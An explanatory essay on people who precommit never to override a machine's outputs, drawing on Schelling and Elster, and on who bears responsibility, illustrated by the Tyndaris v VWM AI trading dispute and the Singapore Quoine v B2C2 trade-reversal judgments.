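# Humans Who Bind Themselves Never to Override an AI, and Who Is Responsible for the Results

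## What it means to bind oneself never to override a machine

In a no-override arrangement, a human commits in advance to carry out a machine's outputs without intervening. People have made such arrangements in finance, blockchain governance and politics, usually because they want others to trust the result. These arrangements raise the question of who is responsible when the result is bad.

In a hypothetical case, a small charity gives ten grants a year. In January its director announces that an AI model will rank all the applications and that the charity will fund the top ten, whatever they are. The announcement is a precommitment, a step taken now that removes a later choice or makes it harder. The director has given up discretion, the freedom to decide each case as it arises. In June the model ranks a badly run project fourth. Striking that project from the list would be an override,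 a human act that stops, changes or reverses a machine's decision. Economists also distinguish commitment from discretion in formal models. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026), for example, treats an algorithm's fixed rule as commitment and human oversight as the discretion that a decision-maker keeps.

### Credibility and neutrality

People bind themselves in this way for two reasons, credibility and neutrality. Others are more likely to believe a threat or promise when its maker cannot withdraw it. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), using the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Declaring $16,000 the limit achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would pay more rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if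 the price paid exceeds $16,000. At any price *p* above that limit, the buyer would now gain 20,000 − *p* − 5,000, which is always negative, so the buyer does better to walk away. A seller who can see this does better to accept $16,000 than to lose the sale.

The seller has to see the commitment, because, as Schelling points out, a commitment the other side doesn't know about gives up flexibility for nothing. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations in which the idea kept coming up in practice.

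The charity's promise can affect applicants much as the bet affects the seller. If they believe the director cannot reorder the list, they have no reason to lobby the director. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, makes a similar point about AI agents that carry out commitments for people. Such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate more to the machine.

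A different aim is neutrality, meaning that no person's favour or interest can enter the decision. Schelling mentions a Yale rule that denied instructors the power to change a course grade once they had recorded it. He lists it among protections against threats, but it also shuts out favours, since an instructor's friend gains no more by pleading than a stranger does.

This kind of neutrality begins only once the binding takes effect. Before that, somebody chose the charity's model, wrote the ranking instructions and decided which questions to put on the application form. A director who wanted a friend's project to win could try five models in private and then publicly promise to obey the one that ranked it highest.

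The standard image of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore any later order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster based a general theory on this scene. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, treats it as a case in which having fewer options is better than having more. Elster argues that people restrict their own choices to protect themselves against passion, changes in what they want, and time-inconsistency, in which a plan that looked best beforehand no longer looks best when the moment comes. They remove options, attach penalties to them, delay them, or keep themselves from learning that the options exist. Ulysses binds himself to guard against his own later self, whereas Schelling's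 buyer does it to influence somebody else, and the charity's director may be doing both.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, when the same man has given them two contradictory orders. In the story they can tell, because they know that the song has taken away his judgement by the time he gives the second order. The charity's staff face a harder decision. The director who wants to strike out the fourth project in June still has sound judgement, and has now seen the actual list, which was not the case in January. Self-binding is easiest to defend when people expect their judgement to get worse. People who bind themselves to a machine's outputs may be giving up a later judgement that would have been better informed.

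### Four strengths of binding

Ulysses's ropes held only because the crew left them tied. Any form of self-binding likewise depends on who can still undo it and how difficult or damaging that would be. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the forms are a public promise, a contract, an institutional rule and a technical lock.

A person who has made a public promise can break it alone and at any time, at the expense of their reputation. As Schelling observes, their reputation suffers only if the public knows both the original position and the final outcome. If the charity publishes its grants but keeps the ranking secret, nobody can tell whether the director moved a project from fourth place to eleventh, so the director can break the promise without harm to their reputation.

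A contract adds a financial penalty and a second party who can waive it. The charity might agree with a donor to return a £100,000 gift if it departs from the ranking. It can then depart from the ranking and return the money, or ask the donor for a release. Schelling thought contracts were weaker than they look because the other party can be persuaded to grant one. In the house example, the seller can negotiate with the person who took the bet instead of the buyer. The seller offers that person a modest sum to release the buyer and threatens otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the bet pays nothing. The contract holds better if that person is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

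When the commitment is an institutional rule, such as a statute or a clause in an organisation's constitution, the person in office can no longer undo it. Only the body with power over the rule can change it, and that body has to find the votes and wait for the procedure. Schelling imagines a buying agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent cannot offer more during the negotiation, but the board can raise the limit at its next meeting. If the charity's trustees wrote the ranking into its constitution, the director would be stuck with the fourth project in June, but the trustees could release next year's director from the rule.

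A technical lock removes the ability to perform an act. Schelling's examples are the time lock on a bank vault and a truck with a sign warning that the driver does not control its alarm and locks. Whoever holds the key or can alter the device can undo a lock, though sometimes nobody can. Undoing one can mean anything from waiting until morning to destroying the vault. As an extreme case, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites Perimeter, a Soviet system for guaranteeing a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, there would have been little chance to call it off. Yet a lock prevents only the act it covers. If software paid the charity's top ten applicants automatically, the trustees could still empty the account the day before.

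The parties can add an escape clause to a commitment of any of these strengths, which allows an override only in stated circumstances or subject to a stated penalty. For example, the charity could reserve the right to refuse a grant if there is proof of fraud.

Blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep in step so that no single operator can rewrite them, have made technical locks easy to build. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an organisation that people run through smart contracts and the votes of token holders. A governance token is a digital unit that carries such a vote, and people who hold more tokens usually have more voting power. Immutable code is a smart contract that nobody, including its authors, can change or remove. Authors often keep a key that lets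 them replace the program, or give that power to token holders, which makes the contract more like an institutional rule than a lock. Most smart contracts are ordinary software with no AI in them.

### Why an AI is not a written rule

A person who promises to obey a machine agrees to something different if the machine is AI rather than ordinary software. Suppose the charity had used a written rule instead of a model: fund applicants from the poorest districts first, and within a district take the earliest application. Before agreeing, the director and the trustees could have worked out who would win under any set of applications they imagined, and so could have found any bad consequences of the rule.

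Much the same is true of older AI. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, notes that people supplied the rules in "rule-based" systems, so the same input gave the same output and users could predict it more easily. Machine-learning systems instead learn from data how to produce outputs, and even their developers have difficulty knowing why a system produced a given output.

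The computer scientist and philosopher Andreas Matthias had drawn this contrast two decades earlier in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He wrote that engineers can inspect and correct the rules in an expert system at any time, but that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned. Engineers can observe how it responds to test cases. Researchers have since found ways to identify some of what a network has stored, but for a large model these methods are far from letting a user predict its output in every case.

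The charity's director could sensibly run last year's 300 applications through the model and look at the ranking. This would show how the model treats similar applications, but much less about how it would treat applicants who write in an unfamiliar style or have learned what the model ranks highly.

The problem is worse if the system keeps learning after the promise. Matthias gives the example of an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Its manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Anyone who promises to obey such a system is promising to obey later versions that nobody has tested. Freezing the model removes only this difficulty.

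The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, similarly defines AI as autonomous technology. According to *AI and liability*, a summary of the draft statement by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce uses "autonomous" to mean that the output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control over the output.

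A careful reader of a written rule has a chance of finding the bad case before signing, while someone who signs up to a model has mostly seen samples of its output. This difference can be overstated, since long written rules also surprise the people who wrote them, and few people could read the code of a large conventional program.

A no-override arrangement also differs from trusting a machine too much. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. They had discretion and failed to use it well. Psychologists call it automation bias when people defer to a machine more than its record warrants. The charity's director, by contrast, deliberately gave up discretion and announced it. A manager who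 signs off every output of a program without reading it has not made such an arrangement unless the manager has also promised not to intervene. In the director's case, one therefore looks for fault first in the January promise, rather than in a decision like the one the operators made in the minute before the launch.

### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose the charity pays the fourth-ranked project and the project's managers steal the money. Asking who is responsible then involves at least three questions.

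Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from causing an outcome. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may not be blameworthy if they had no reason to expect it. The director's promise helped cause the loss, but whether the director deserves blame depends on other facts, such as what the director knew about the model and how easily the charity could have kept a way out of the promise.

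Liability is a legal duty to pay, stop or be punished for a harm or a breach. It does not always depend on blame. A charity that had taken every care might still owe its donor money under a contract. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the final version of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, which concludes that existing English law on contracts and on civil wrongs such as negligence will govern most harms from AI. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, said in remarks reported by the Law Gazette that in the real world there is a user who decided to deploy the AI, and that in most real examples this use causes the harm. A user who has announced that decision publicly is especially easy to identify.

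Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. Under this definition, publishing every ranking online makes the charity transparent, but its director is accountable only if the trustees or a regulator can demand an explanation and act on it.

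Using an AI also makes a decision harder to explain. The director can say why the charity adopted the model, but probably not why the model ranked that project fourth. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a doctor in the same position, who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI.

A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm for which, some philosophers argue, no human can fairly be blamed. Matthias, who introduced the idea in 2004, argued that blame requires control, and that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict its behaviour well enough to control it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci class this as a gap in culpability and add that bureaucracies and companies can produce such gaps without any learning machine, so the problem can arise with ordinary software too. Legal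 Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports that the Law Commission has warned of a legal counterpart, "liability gaps", in which no person or company would be liable for what an AI system does.

Matthias's operators lack control because of how learning machines work. The charity's director lacks it partly for that reason and partly because of a promise the director was free not to make. Philosophers disagree about how much that promise affects the director's responsibility.

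## An investment account traded only on an AI's signals: Tyndaris v VWM

In 2017 the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan put money into an account that was to trade on an AI's signals without human intervention. The account lost about $22 million in roughly two months, and Li's company and the account's manager went to court over who owed money to whom. They settled before trial, so the public record is mostly each side's allegations.

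### The agreement

Li met Raffaele Costa, the founder of the investment firm Tyndaris, over lunch in Dubai on 19 March 2017. Costa described a hedge fund that would manage money entirely by AI. According to a 2019 Bloomberg report, based on court filings and republished by the trade magazine Financial Advisor, Li wrote to Costa before a dinner three days later that the fund was "exactly my kind of thing".

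The AI, called K1, was developed by the Austrian company 42.cx. As Costa presented it, K1 would search news and social media in real time for signs of investors' mood and use them to predict the price of US stock futures, contracts to trade at a fixed price on a later date. It would then send orders to a broker and adjust its strategy as it learned. Costa showed Li simulations, run on past data, in which K1 earned double-digit returns. The two men later disagreed about how thorough this back-testing had been.

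Later that year Li's company, MMWWVWM Limited (VWM), signed an agreement for Tyndaris to manage the account. *AI-powered investments* (2019), which Simmons & Simmons lawyers wrote after reading both sides' pleadings, reports that VWM wanted trading without human intervention to remove emotion and bias, and that investment decisions were to be based solely on K1's signals.

Li's motive was therefore neutrality, as he wanted to keep human feeling out of the trades and had no rival or applicant to convince. The charity's director gave up their own discretion, but this agreement mainly restricted the discretion of Tyndaris, which had to follow K1 for the benefit of a client who could change his mind.

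### Two months of trading

Trading began on 19 December 2017, according to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*. The plan was to reach $5 billion, but the account's exposure peaked at $2.5 billion. About $250 million of this was Li's own cash, and the rest was borrowed from Citigroup. If the whole account was invested, a 1% fall in the market would cost Li about 10% of his cash.

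Li soon complained that he had expected K1 to trade at the best moments of the day, whereas it made a single trade in the morning if it found a clear signal, and sometimes went days without trading. In one message to Costa he also objected that K1 took adverse price movements "on the chin", which meant hoping that losses would not reach its stop-loss. A stop-loss is an instruction to close a position automatically once losses reach a set level.

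On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 placed an order for $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, predicting that the index would rise. New figures then showed that US inflation had risen faster than expected, and the index fell. The position reached its stop-loss of 1.4% and closed. Financial Advisor reports that the account lost $20.5 million, about 8% of the cash Li had put in. The index recovered within hours.

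After one very bad day, and before the end of the month, VWM demanded that Tyndaris suspend trading and Li withdrew his money. The rule against human intervention was only a term in a contract, and VWM, as the client, could halt trading.

The demand can look like the kind of emotional reaction that Li had wanted to keep out of his investments, but it may equally have been a sound decision. By February he had two months of live results, which he had lacked when he signed, and a calm investor might have drawn the same conclusion from them. The agreement kept people out of individual trades but left a human the much larger choice of whether to keep using K1 at all. Some laws now require a human to keep this kind of power.

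### Who was supposed to set the stop-loss

Most of the money was lost in one trade, and the size of that loss depended on the 1.4% limit. The people involved disagreed about where such a limit was supposed to come from.

Li said Costa had told him that K1 would use its own "deep-learning capability" to choose a suitable stop-loss level each day, based on factors such as volatility. Costa denied this and said he had told Li that humans would set the level. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, told Bloomberg that K1 was never designed to set stop-losses. He said it produced only two kinds of signal about investors' mood: a general one that Tyndaris could use to enter a position, and a dynamic one that it could use to leave or change one. It was up to Tyndaris whether and how to act on them.

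All three had an interest in their own version. Mattes's, for example, moved responsibility from his company to Tyndaris. Simmons & Simmons describe the arrangement more as Li did, with K1 setting the stop-losses algorithmically.

Li's lawyers argued that the market's quick recovery showed the limit to be "crude and inappropriate". The recovery alone is weak evidence, because a stop-loss protects against the possibility that prices will keep falling, and it will look like a mistake in hindsight whenever they rise again. Market conditions that month give Li a better argument. Bloomberg notes that a sudden collapse of bets on calm trading had shaken markets in February 2018. When prices are swinging widely, an ordinary day's movement can reach a tight limit, so a system that really adjusted its stop-loss for volatility might have set a wider one or bought less.

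If Costa or Mattes was right, the account was never free of human judgement. Somebody at Tyndaris had to choose the limit at which K1's trade would close, and if Mattes was right, somebody also had to decide how to turn a signal about mood into an order. Choosing a limit in advance does not override the machine, but it still takes judgement. If Li was right, K1 should have chosen the limit. He complained that K1 did not work as Costa had described. The parties had agreed to keep humans out without a shared understanding of which decisions the machine would make.

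### What the two sides sued over

Tyndaris sued VWM for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging misrepresentation, which in English law is roughly a false statement of fact that leads someone to enter a contract. To win, VWM had to prove that Tyndaris had described K1 falsely and that VWM had relied on the description. It did not also have to prove that K1 had traded badly.

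Tyndaris denied exaggerating K1's abilities, and its lawyers said that nobody had guaranteed Li a profit, according to Financial Advisor. The lack of a guarantee would be a defence against a client who complained only of losing money, but not against one who said the system was different from what he had been promised.

Some of the disputed statements were about K1's behaviour. In response to the complaint that K1 traded only once a day, Costa's lawyers said he had told Li that trading on multiple signals was an eventual aim. A false statement about what a system can already do may be a misrepresentation, but an honest statement about a future aim generally is not.

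Li's lawyers also alleged that Costa had said K1's technicians had been involved in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Mattes told Bloomberg that none of his scientific advisers had worked on Deep Blue. One of them, Vladimir Arlazarov, had developed a Soviet chess program called Kaissa in the 1960s. Arlazarov said he had given Mattes general advice but had not worked on K1. A court could have decided whether Costa made the claim about Deep Blue, and whether it was true, without examining K1's code.

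Unsurprisingly, a dispute about an opaque system turned into one about sales talk, because the less a buyer can learn from the system, the more they have to rely on the seller's honesty. Li had no written trading rule to read before signing, only simulations and Costa's descriptions. Marcus Storr, who chooses hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, told Bloomberg that investors like him "can't judge the codes" and have to judge a fund's set-up and research capacity instead.

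Later American cases have involved much simpler falsehoods. *Vegas Firm's Options Trading Bots Didn't Really Exist, SEC Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the US securities regulator accuses a company of raising $4.7 million for automated trading technology it did not have. *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal* (Ruscoe, 2025) reports on a self-styled hedge fund chief who pleaded guilty to a scam involving claims of AI trading. K1 did exist and produce signals, so a court would have had to decide whether, and how far, it fell short of what Costa had said about it.

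### The care owed to a client who wants no intervention

A second issue in the pleadings bears more directly on no-override arrangements. According to Simmons & Simmons, the parties disputed whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional discretionary manager in using K1, and how much human intervention was appropriate. A discretionary manager can trade for a client without asking permission each time. VWM had hired Tyndaris in that role but asked it to leave the decisions to K1.

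Investment managers normally owe their clients reasonable care and skill, whether or not the contract says so. Simmons & Simmons add that a manager may be responsible to clients for a system that another company built. It is harder to say what reasonable care requires when the client has asked the manager not to intervene.

A manager in Tyndaris's position could argue that stepping in on 14 February would have broken the agreement. If a trader had cancelled K1's order and the index had risen, the client could have complained that it had missed a profit because of the human emotion it had paid to avoid. A client could reply that asking for trades without emotion did not excuse the manager from taking care. A competent manager can test a system, limit the size of its positions and choose a sensible stop-loss before the market opens, without overriding individual trades.

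The manager's argument is fairly strong for the day of the loss but much weaker for the preparation before it. A promise not to intervene makes preparation more important, because the manager cannot correct mistakes later. Simmons & Simmons say that AI may need more extensive testing than other trading software, and that the tests should resemble live trading as closely as possible.

The account had several weeks of disappointing results between the preparation and the bad day. A manager can warn a client that the system is performing poorly without overriding it, because the client still decides whether to continue. The parties could also have agreed on an escape clause, such as a pause in trading to talk once total losses reached $10 million. Such a rule would have kept moods out of daily trading while giving both sides a planned time to reconsider.

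Simmons & Simmons recommend that managers write a document for clients that explains the model, its data, the testing and the level of human oversight. If Tyndaris and VWM had agreed on one that covered the stop-loss, they would have had little basis for arguing about who was to set it.

More recent guidance also suggests that using an AI does not end a professional's duty of care. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its final statement, published in July 2026, that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for not using it where a competent colleague would have. Neither conclusion settles how much a client's own instructions reduce the duty in a case like Li's, where the client wanted the professional to use the AI and not interfere with it.

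### Why nobody had to blame the AI

Tyndaris said that VWM owed it fees, and VWM said that Tyndaris had misled it. Neither claim required proof that K1 was at fault. The candidates for blame in an NZ Herald commentary were all people or companies, including Tyndaris, Costa, the employees who might have been expected to set stop-losses, and the software's developer.

The law gave the parties little reason to try to hold the AI itself liable. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent Developments in UK Disputes* (2026) summarises the taskforce's draft statement, under which an AI has no legal personality and so cannot be liable for harm. Discussing this dispute in *Use of AI Algorithm Triggers Lawsuit and Countersuit*, Thompson (2019) similarly wrote that under Canadian law only someone with legal personality can owe a duty of care.

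A defendant might still argue that the AI's own unforeseeable decision broke the chain of causation between the defendant's actions and the loss. Simmons & Simmons called this the "computer did it" argument, thought it might not arise in the Tyndaris case, and doubted that it would persuade a court in the near future. The firm also noted that a Singapore court had recently looked to the programmer's state of mind in a case about a largely deterministic trading program, which left open how courts would treat a system that learns.

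Thompson shows that the excuse could be stronger in Quebec. Under the province's civil code, the custodian of a thing must pay for injury caused by its "autonomous act" unless the custodian proves an absence of fault. Custodians usually do this by showing that the act was unforeseeable and that no reasonable step would have prevented it. Thompson suggests that the unpredictability of AI might therefore help a defendant. But a manager who had agreed in advance not to intervene would have difficulty showing that no reasonable step was available, since the opponent could argue that the manager might reasonably have refused or limited the agreement.

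### The settlement

The trial was due in the spring or summer of 2020. The parties settled that May, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025). The High Court issued a ruling in the case, [2020] EWHC 778 (Comm), but no court decided what Tyndaris had said about K1, how well it had tested the system or how much human intervention was appropriate, so the case sets no precedent on those issues.

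The taskforce's statement is now the fullest guide to how an English court might approach them, although it does not bind judges. It is not entirely independent of the earlier commentary on the case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's page *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* lists the barrister Jacob Turner, who co-wrote the Simmons & Simmons article, as a member of the drafting team.

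## An exchange that undid its program's trades: Quoine v B2C2

No court decided whether Tyndaris should have stepped in to stop K1. In a Singapore case about trades made in April 2017, a human did step in, and the courts held that this broke a contract. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had told its users that filled orders were irreversible, but it reversed some that had gone through at about 250 times the market price.

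The Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), and the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment on appeal, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), deal with liability for breaking a promise not to override, and with whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract. The programs were ordinary software, not AI, but the judgments are still relevant to any no-override arrangement.

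### How the trades happened

Quoine ran an exchange where users could trade one cryptocurrency for another, in this case bitcoin and ether. One ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell so that others can always trade. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place these offers. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, estimated that Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange.

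On 13 April, Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems but failed to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off, so nobody noticed.

Trading was slow, and the old orders lasted until late on 19 April. By then few offers to sell ether remained. Two users, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange's software constantly estimated what it would cost them to buy back the ether they owed, using the offers then on the exchange. With so few left, the estimate rose until both accounts failed the exchange's collateral test. The software then automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, with no upper limit.

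The forced purchases for Pulsar started at about 0.039 bitcoin per ether and used up Quoine's last offer at 0.042, then other traders' offers at between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin. At 11.52 p.m. software run by B2C2, an English trading firm, placed offers to sell ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. No cheaper offers were left, so the exchange's software accepted B2C2's.

Those offers came from a number that B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had put into his program ten months earlier. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. It would have stopped without any usable offers, so Boonen gave it a permanent fallback price, which was 10 bitcoin for selling ether.

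B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, in 13 trades by the appeal judges' count and seven by the trial judge's. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. At the dollar rates in B2C2's own software, the ether was worth about $15,000 and the bitcoin $3.7 million. Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange's software deducted more than 3,000 because Quoine had not programmed it to check the balance first.

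B2C2's program immediately began selling the bitcoin and sold nearly a third of it on nine other exchanges. The next day Lozada saw the trades. With strong encouragement from Pulsar, he cancelled them and took the bitcoin out of B2C2's account.

### Why the reversal was a breach

Under Quoine's terms of use, the exchange notified users once it had filled an order, and "such an action is irreversible". No technical mechanism enforced this contract term. Quoine controlled the database that recorded its users' balances, so it could reverse the trades, but B2C2 could sue it afterwards.

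Quoine argued that the clause stopped only traders, not the exchange, from reversing a trade. The courts disagreed because the agreement was between Quoine and each user, the sentences on either side of the clause limited Quoine's own liability, and the word "irreversible" was unqualified. Quoine also asked the courts to read in an unwritten term that would let it reverse trades at abnormal prices after a system failure. They refused because Singapore courts imply a term only to fill a gap that the parties did not think about, and this agreement already covered reversal.

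Quoine's third argument relied on a page of risk warnings it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades. The page included a sentence allowing Quoine to cancel a transaction based on "an aberrant value". Quoine had reserved the right to change its terms with or without notice, and it claimed that posting the page had changed them. The courts held that users needed some reasonable means of learning about a change, and that nobody would look for a change of terms in a list of risks. If Quoine had won this point, it could have withdrawn its promise at any time without telling anyone.

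The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal added that the sentence would not have helped Quoine anyway. It covered prices that the exchange's system had got wrong, but B2C2's program had offered the price its author intended. The majority also rejected the idea that Quoine could review other people's trades for reasonableness and cancel the ones it disliked.

The promise had a commercial purpose. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, thought a new exchange needed certainty to give traders confidence, especially market makers, who balance what they buy on one exchange against what they sell on another. B2C2 traded on 15 exchanges. If an exchange reverses a purchase after the trader has resold the coins elsewhere, the trader has to replace them at the current price. Boonen testified that he would have refused a term allowing Quoine to reverse trades, because he had concerns about Quoine as an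 operator. Traders had reason to be wary, since Quoine ran the exchange, traded on it and lent to its users. In April 2017 it had lent ether to the losing traders, Pulsar and Tomita, and could have been left with the loss if they failed to pay.

B2C2 did not have to prove bad faith, because breach of contract does not require it. Quoine might still have faced a claim if it had kept its promise. Thorley left open whether Pulsar could have sued Quoine for forcing through purchases that Pulsar could not pay for. An operator that promises never to override may therefore face a claim from one user for reversing a trade and a claim from another for the fault that caused the trade.

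Thorley refused to make Quoine hand over the coins because bitcoin had risen sharply by 2019. He left B2C2 to claim damages instead, with the amount to be settled later. He had also found that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2, which would have given B2C2 rights over the coins themselves. All five appeal judges rejected this finding, and it was the only part of the appeal that Quoine won. Quoine pooled its users' coins, and the amount in storage did not have to match the balances in its database, so the judges thought Quoine was more like a bank that owes its customers money.

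### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's most serious defence was that the trades were invalid because of a unilateral mistake, in which one side of a contract makes an error and the other side knows it. In an earlier Singapore case, an employee of an online seller had accidentally priced a $3,854 printer at $66. Several buyers realised the price was a mistake and ordered hundreds, and the courts allowed the seller to refuse to fill the orders.

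The defence takes two forms in Singapore. At common law, a contract is void if the mistake concerns one of its terms, such as the price, and the other party actually knew about the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can also set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known about the mistake but behaved unconscionably.

The printer buyers had seen the price and chosen to order, but in Quoine's case nobody knew about the trades until the programs had made them. Quoine suggested asking what the parties would have known if they had met on a trading floor that night. Thorley called this "wholly artificial" because the parties had all chosen to trade without any human element.

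Thorley looked instead to the person who had written the program. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. He compared it to a kitchen blender or a robot on a car assembly line, which have no knowledge. If a court needs to know the intention behind what a blender does, it considers the intention of the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. For a trading program, he thought, the relevant person was whoever had caused it to work as it did, and that was Boonen.

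Boonen chose the price in June 2016, so he could not have known about a password error in April 2017. The majority on appeal said that a programmer need not foresee the particular mistake. They asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept an offer at 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. They also counted what he or anyone running the program knew up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise a trader who discovered a fault on another exchange could leave a program running to exploit it and still plead ignorance.

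Quoine tried to show that Boonen had planned for this kind of error. His fallback price had once been close to infinity, then about 50 bitcoin, and finally 10. Quoine's expert witness said that the lower figure made a sale more likely, because an exchange might reject an extreme price. Boonen admitted that avoiding rejection was one of his reasons. He also wanted to keep the program running, protect B2C2 in volatile markets, and set a price that B2C2 "would not regret" if someone accepted it. Thorley believed him, and found that he had thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. He described the choice as opportunistic but not sinister.

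The defence therefore failed for lack of knowledge. On appeal, the majority gave a second reason, with which Thorley had disagreed. In their view, Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down. This was a mistake about surrounding circumstances, which does not void a contract at common law. It was not a mistake about a term, because both programs had worked out the price as designed.

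### The dissent and its different test

The appeal judges rejected the mistake defence four to one. The dissenter, Jonathan Mance, thought equity should allow the losing side to undo the trades if every reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have thought they resulted from a fundamental error.

Two facts suited this test. Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", and he had connections to 15 exchanges, where he could have seen that the price of ether had not risen 250-fold overnight. The majority thought the email irrelevant because he sent it after the contracts were made. They added that it counted in his favour, since a man who had planned to profit from a breakdown would have been unlikely to report one.

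Mance objected that the programmer test requires proof either that the programmer predicted what would happen or that no trade at 10 bitcoin could ever be genuine. He also objected that it ignores the state of the market when the contract was made, which courts usually consider first. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords", and using them does not mean accepting whatever they do in extraordinary circumstances. The majority thought the parties had accepted something close to that, because they had agreed to trade without knowing the terms in advance and had not bargained for a right to review the result.

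Suppose Boonen had learned on 15 April that the Quoter Program was down and had left his own program running to profit from it. He would then have had the guilty knowledge the majority looked for, but Quoine might still have lost. Pulsar's mistake would still not have concerned a term, and the majority left open whether equity covers other kinds of mistake. Under Mance's test, Quoine would have won, as it would have on the real facts.

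The trades would have stood under both tests if a genuine market collapse had produced the price. They might also have stood under Mance's test if B2C2's program had already resold all the bitcoin to innocent buyers, because equity protects third parties. Nobody argued that the resale of nearly a third of it prevented a reversal.

Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, but his test would be harder to apply to a less extreme price. At three times the market rate, reasonable traders might disagree about whether something had broken, and an exchange would have to guess whether it could reverse the trade. Under the majority's rule, an exchange should expect to keep its promise unless it can prove that another firm's programmer had the relevant knowledge. That makes the promise more credible, but it also lets some traders keep very large windfalls.

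### Profiting from a machine that has to execute

B2C2 could make so much money because the exchange's software had to buy. The software's orders had no price limit, the borrowers could not stop them, and Quoine had promised not to undo them. A seller loses almost nothing by making an absurd offer to such a buyer, which will take better offers while other sellers are present but has to accept the absurd one if they disappear. According to Mance, B2C2's program seems to have regularly sent offers at its fallback prices, which normally went unfilled.

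The majority's test limits this strategy only for people who intend to profit from mistakes. Singapore law treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, so someone who deliberately avoids learning the obvious gets no protection. But a programmer who sets an extreme price as a general safety measure, without thinking much about who might pay it, can keep the proceeds. Traders therefore have some reason not to look too closely at how their least likely offers might be accepted.

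The operator is better placed to prevent the problem. Thorley listed several precautions that Quoine had not taken:

- an alert when the Quoter Program failed
- an automatic halt when the order book was empty
- a block on orders at abnormal prices
- a price range for forced sales
- a check that borrowers had the assets being sold
- a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades

Quoine added the clause in September 2017, when other exchanges already had one. The other precautions would have taken effect before any trade was made, so Quoine could have taken them without breaking its promise that filled orders were irreversible.

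### If the program had been able to learn

The ruling on breach would apply equally to AI. Quoine promised not to reverse filled orders, and that promise would still have applied if a neural network had placed the orders.

The programmer test is harder to apply to a system that learns. The majority justified the test by saying that a deterministic program does what its programmer told it to do. Suppose B2C2 had used a system that learned by trial and error to maximise profit, and that after many thin markets it had begun asking 10 bitcoin for an ether. Boonen would never have chosen that price or had reasons for it. A court that asked what he knew when he wrote the code might learn nothing, and the contract would then stand however obvious the error. A firm would therefore be more likely to keep its profits if its programmer could foresee less of what the system would do.

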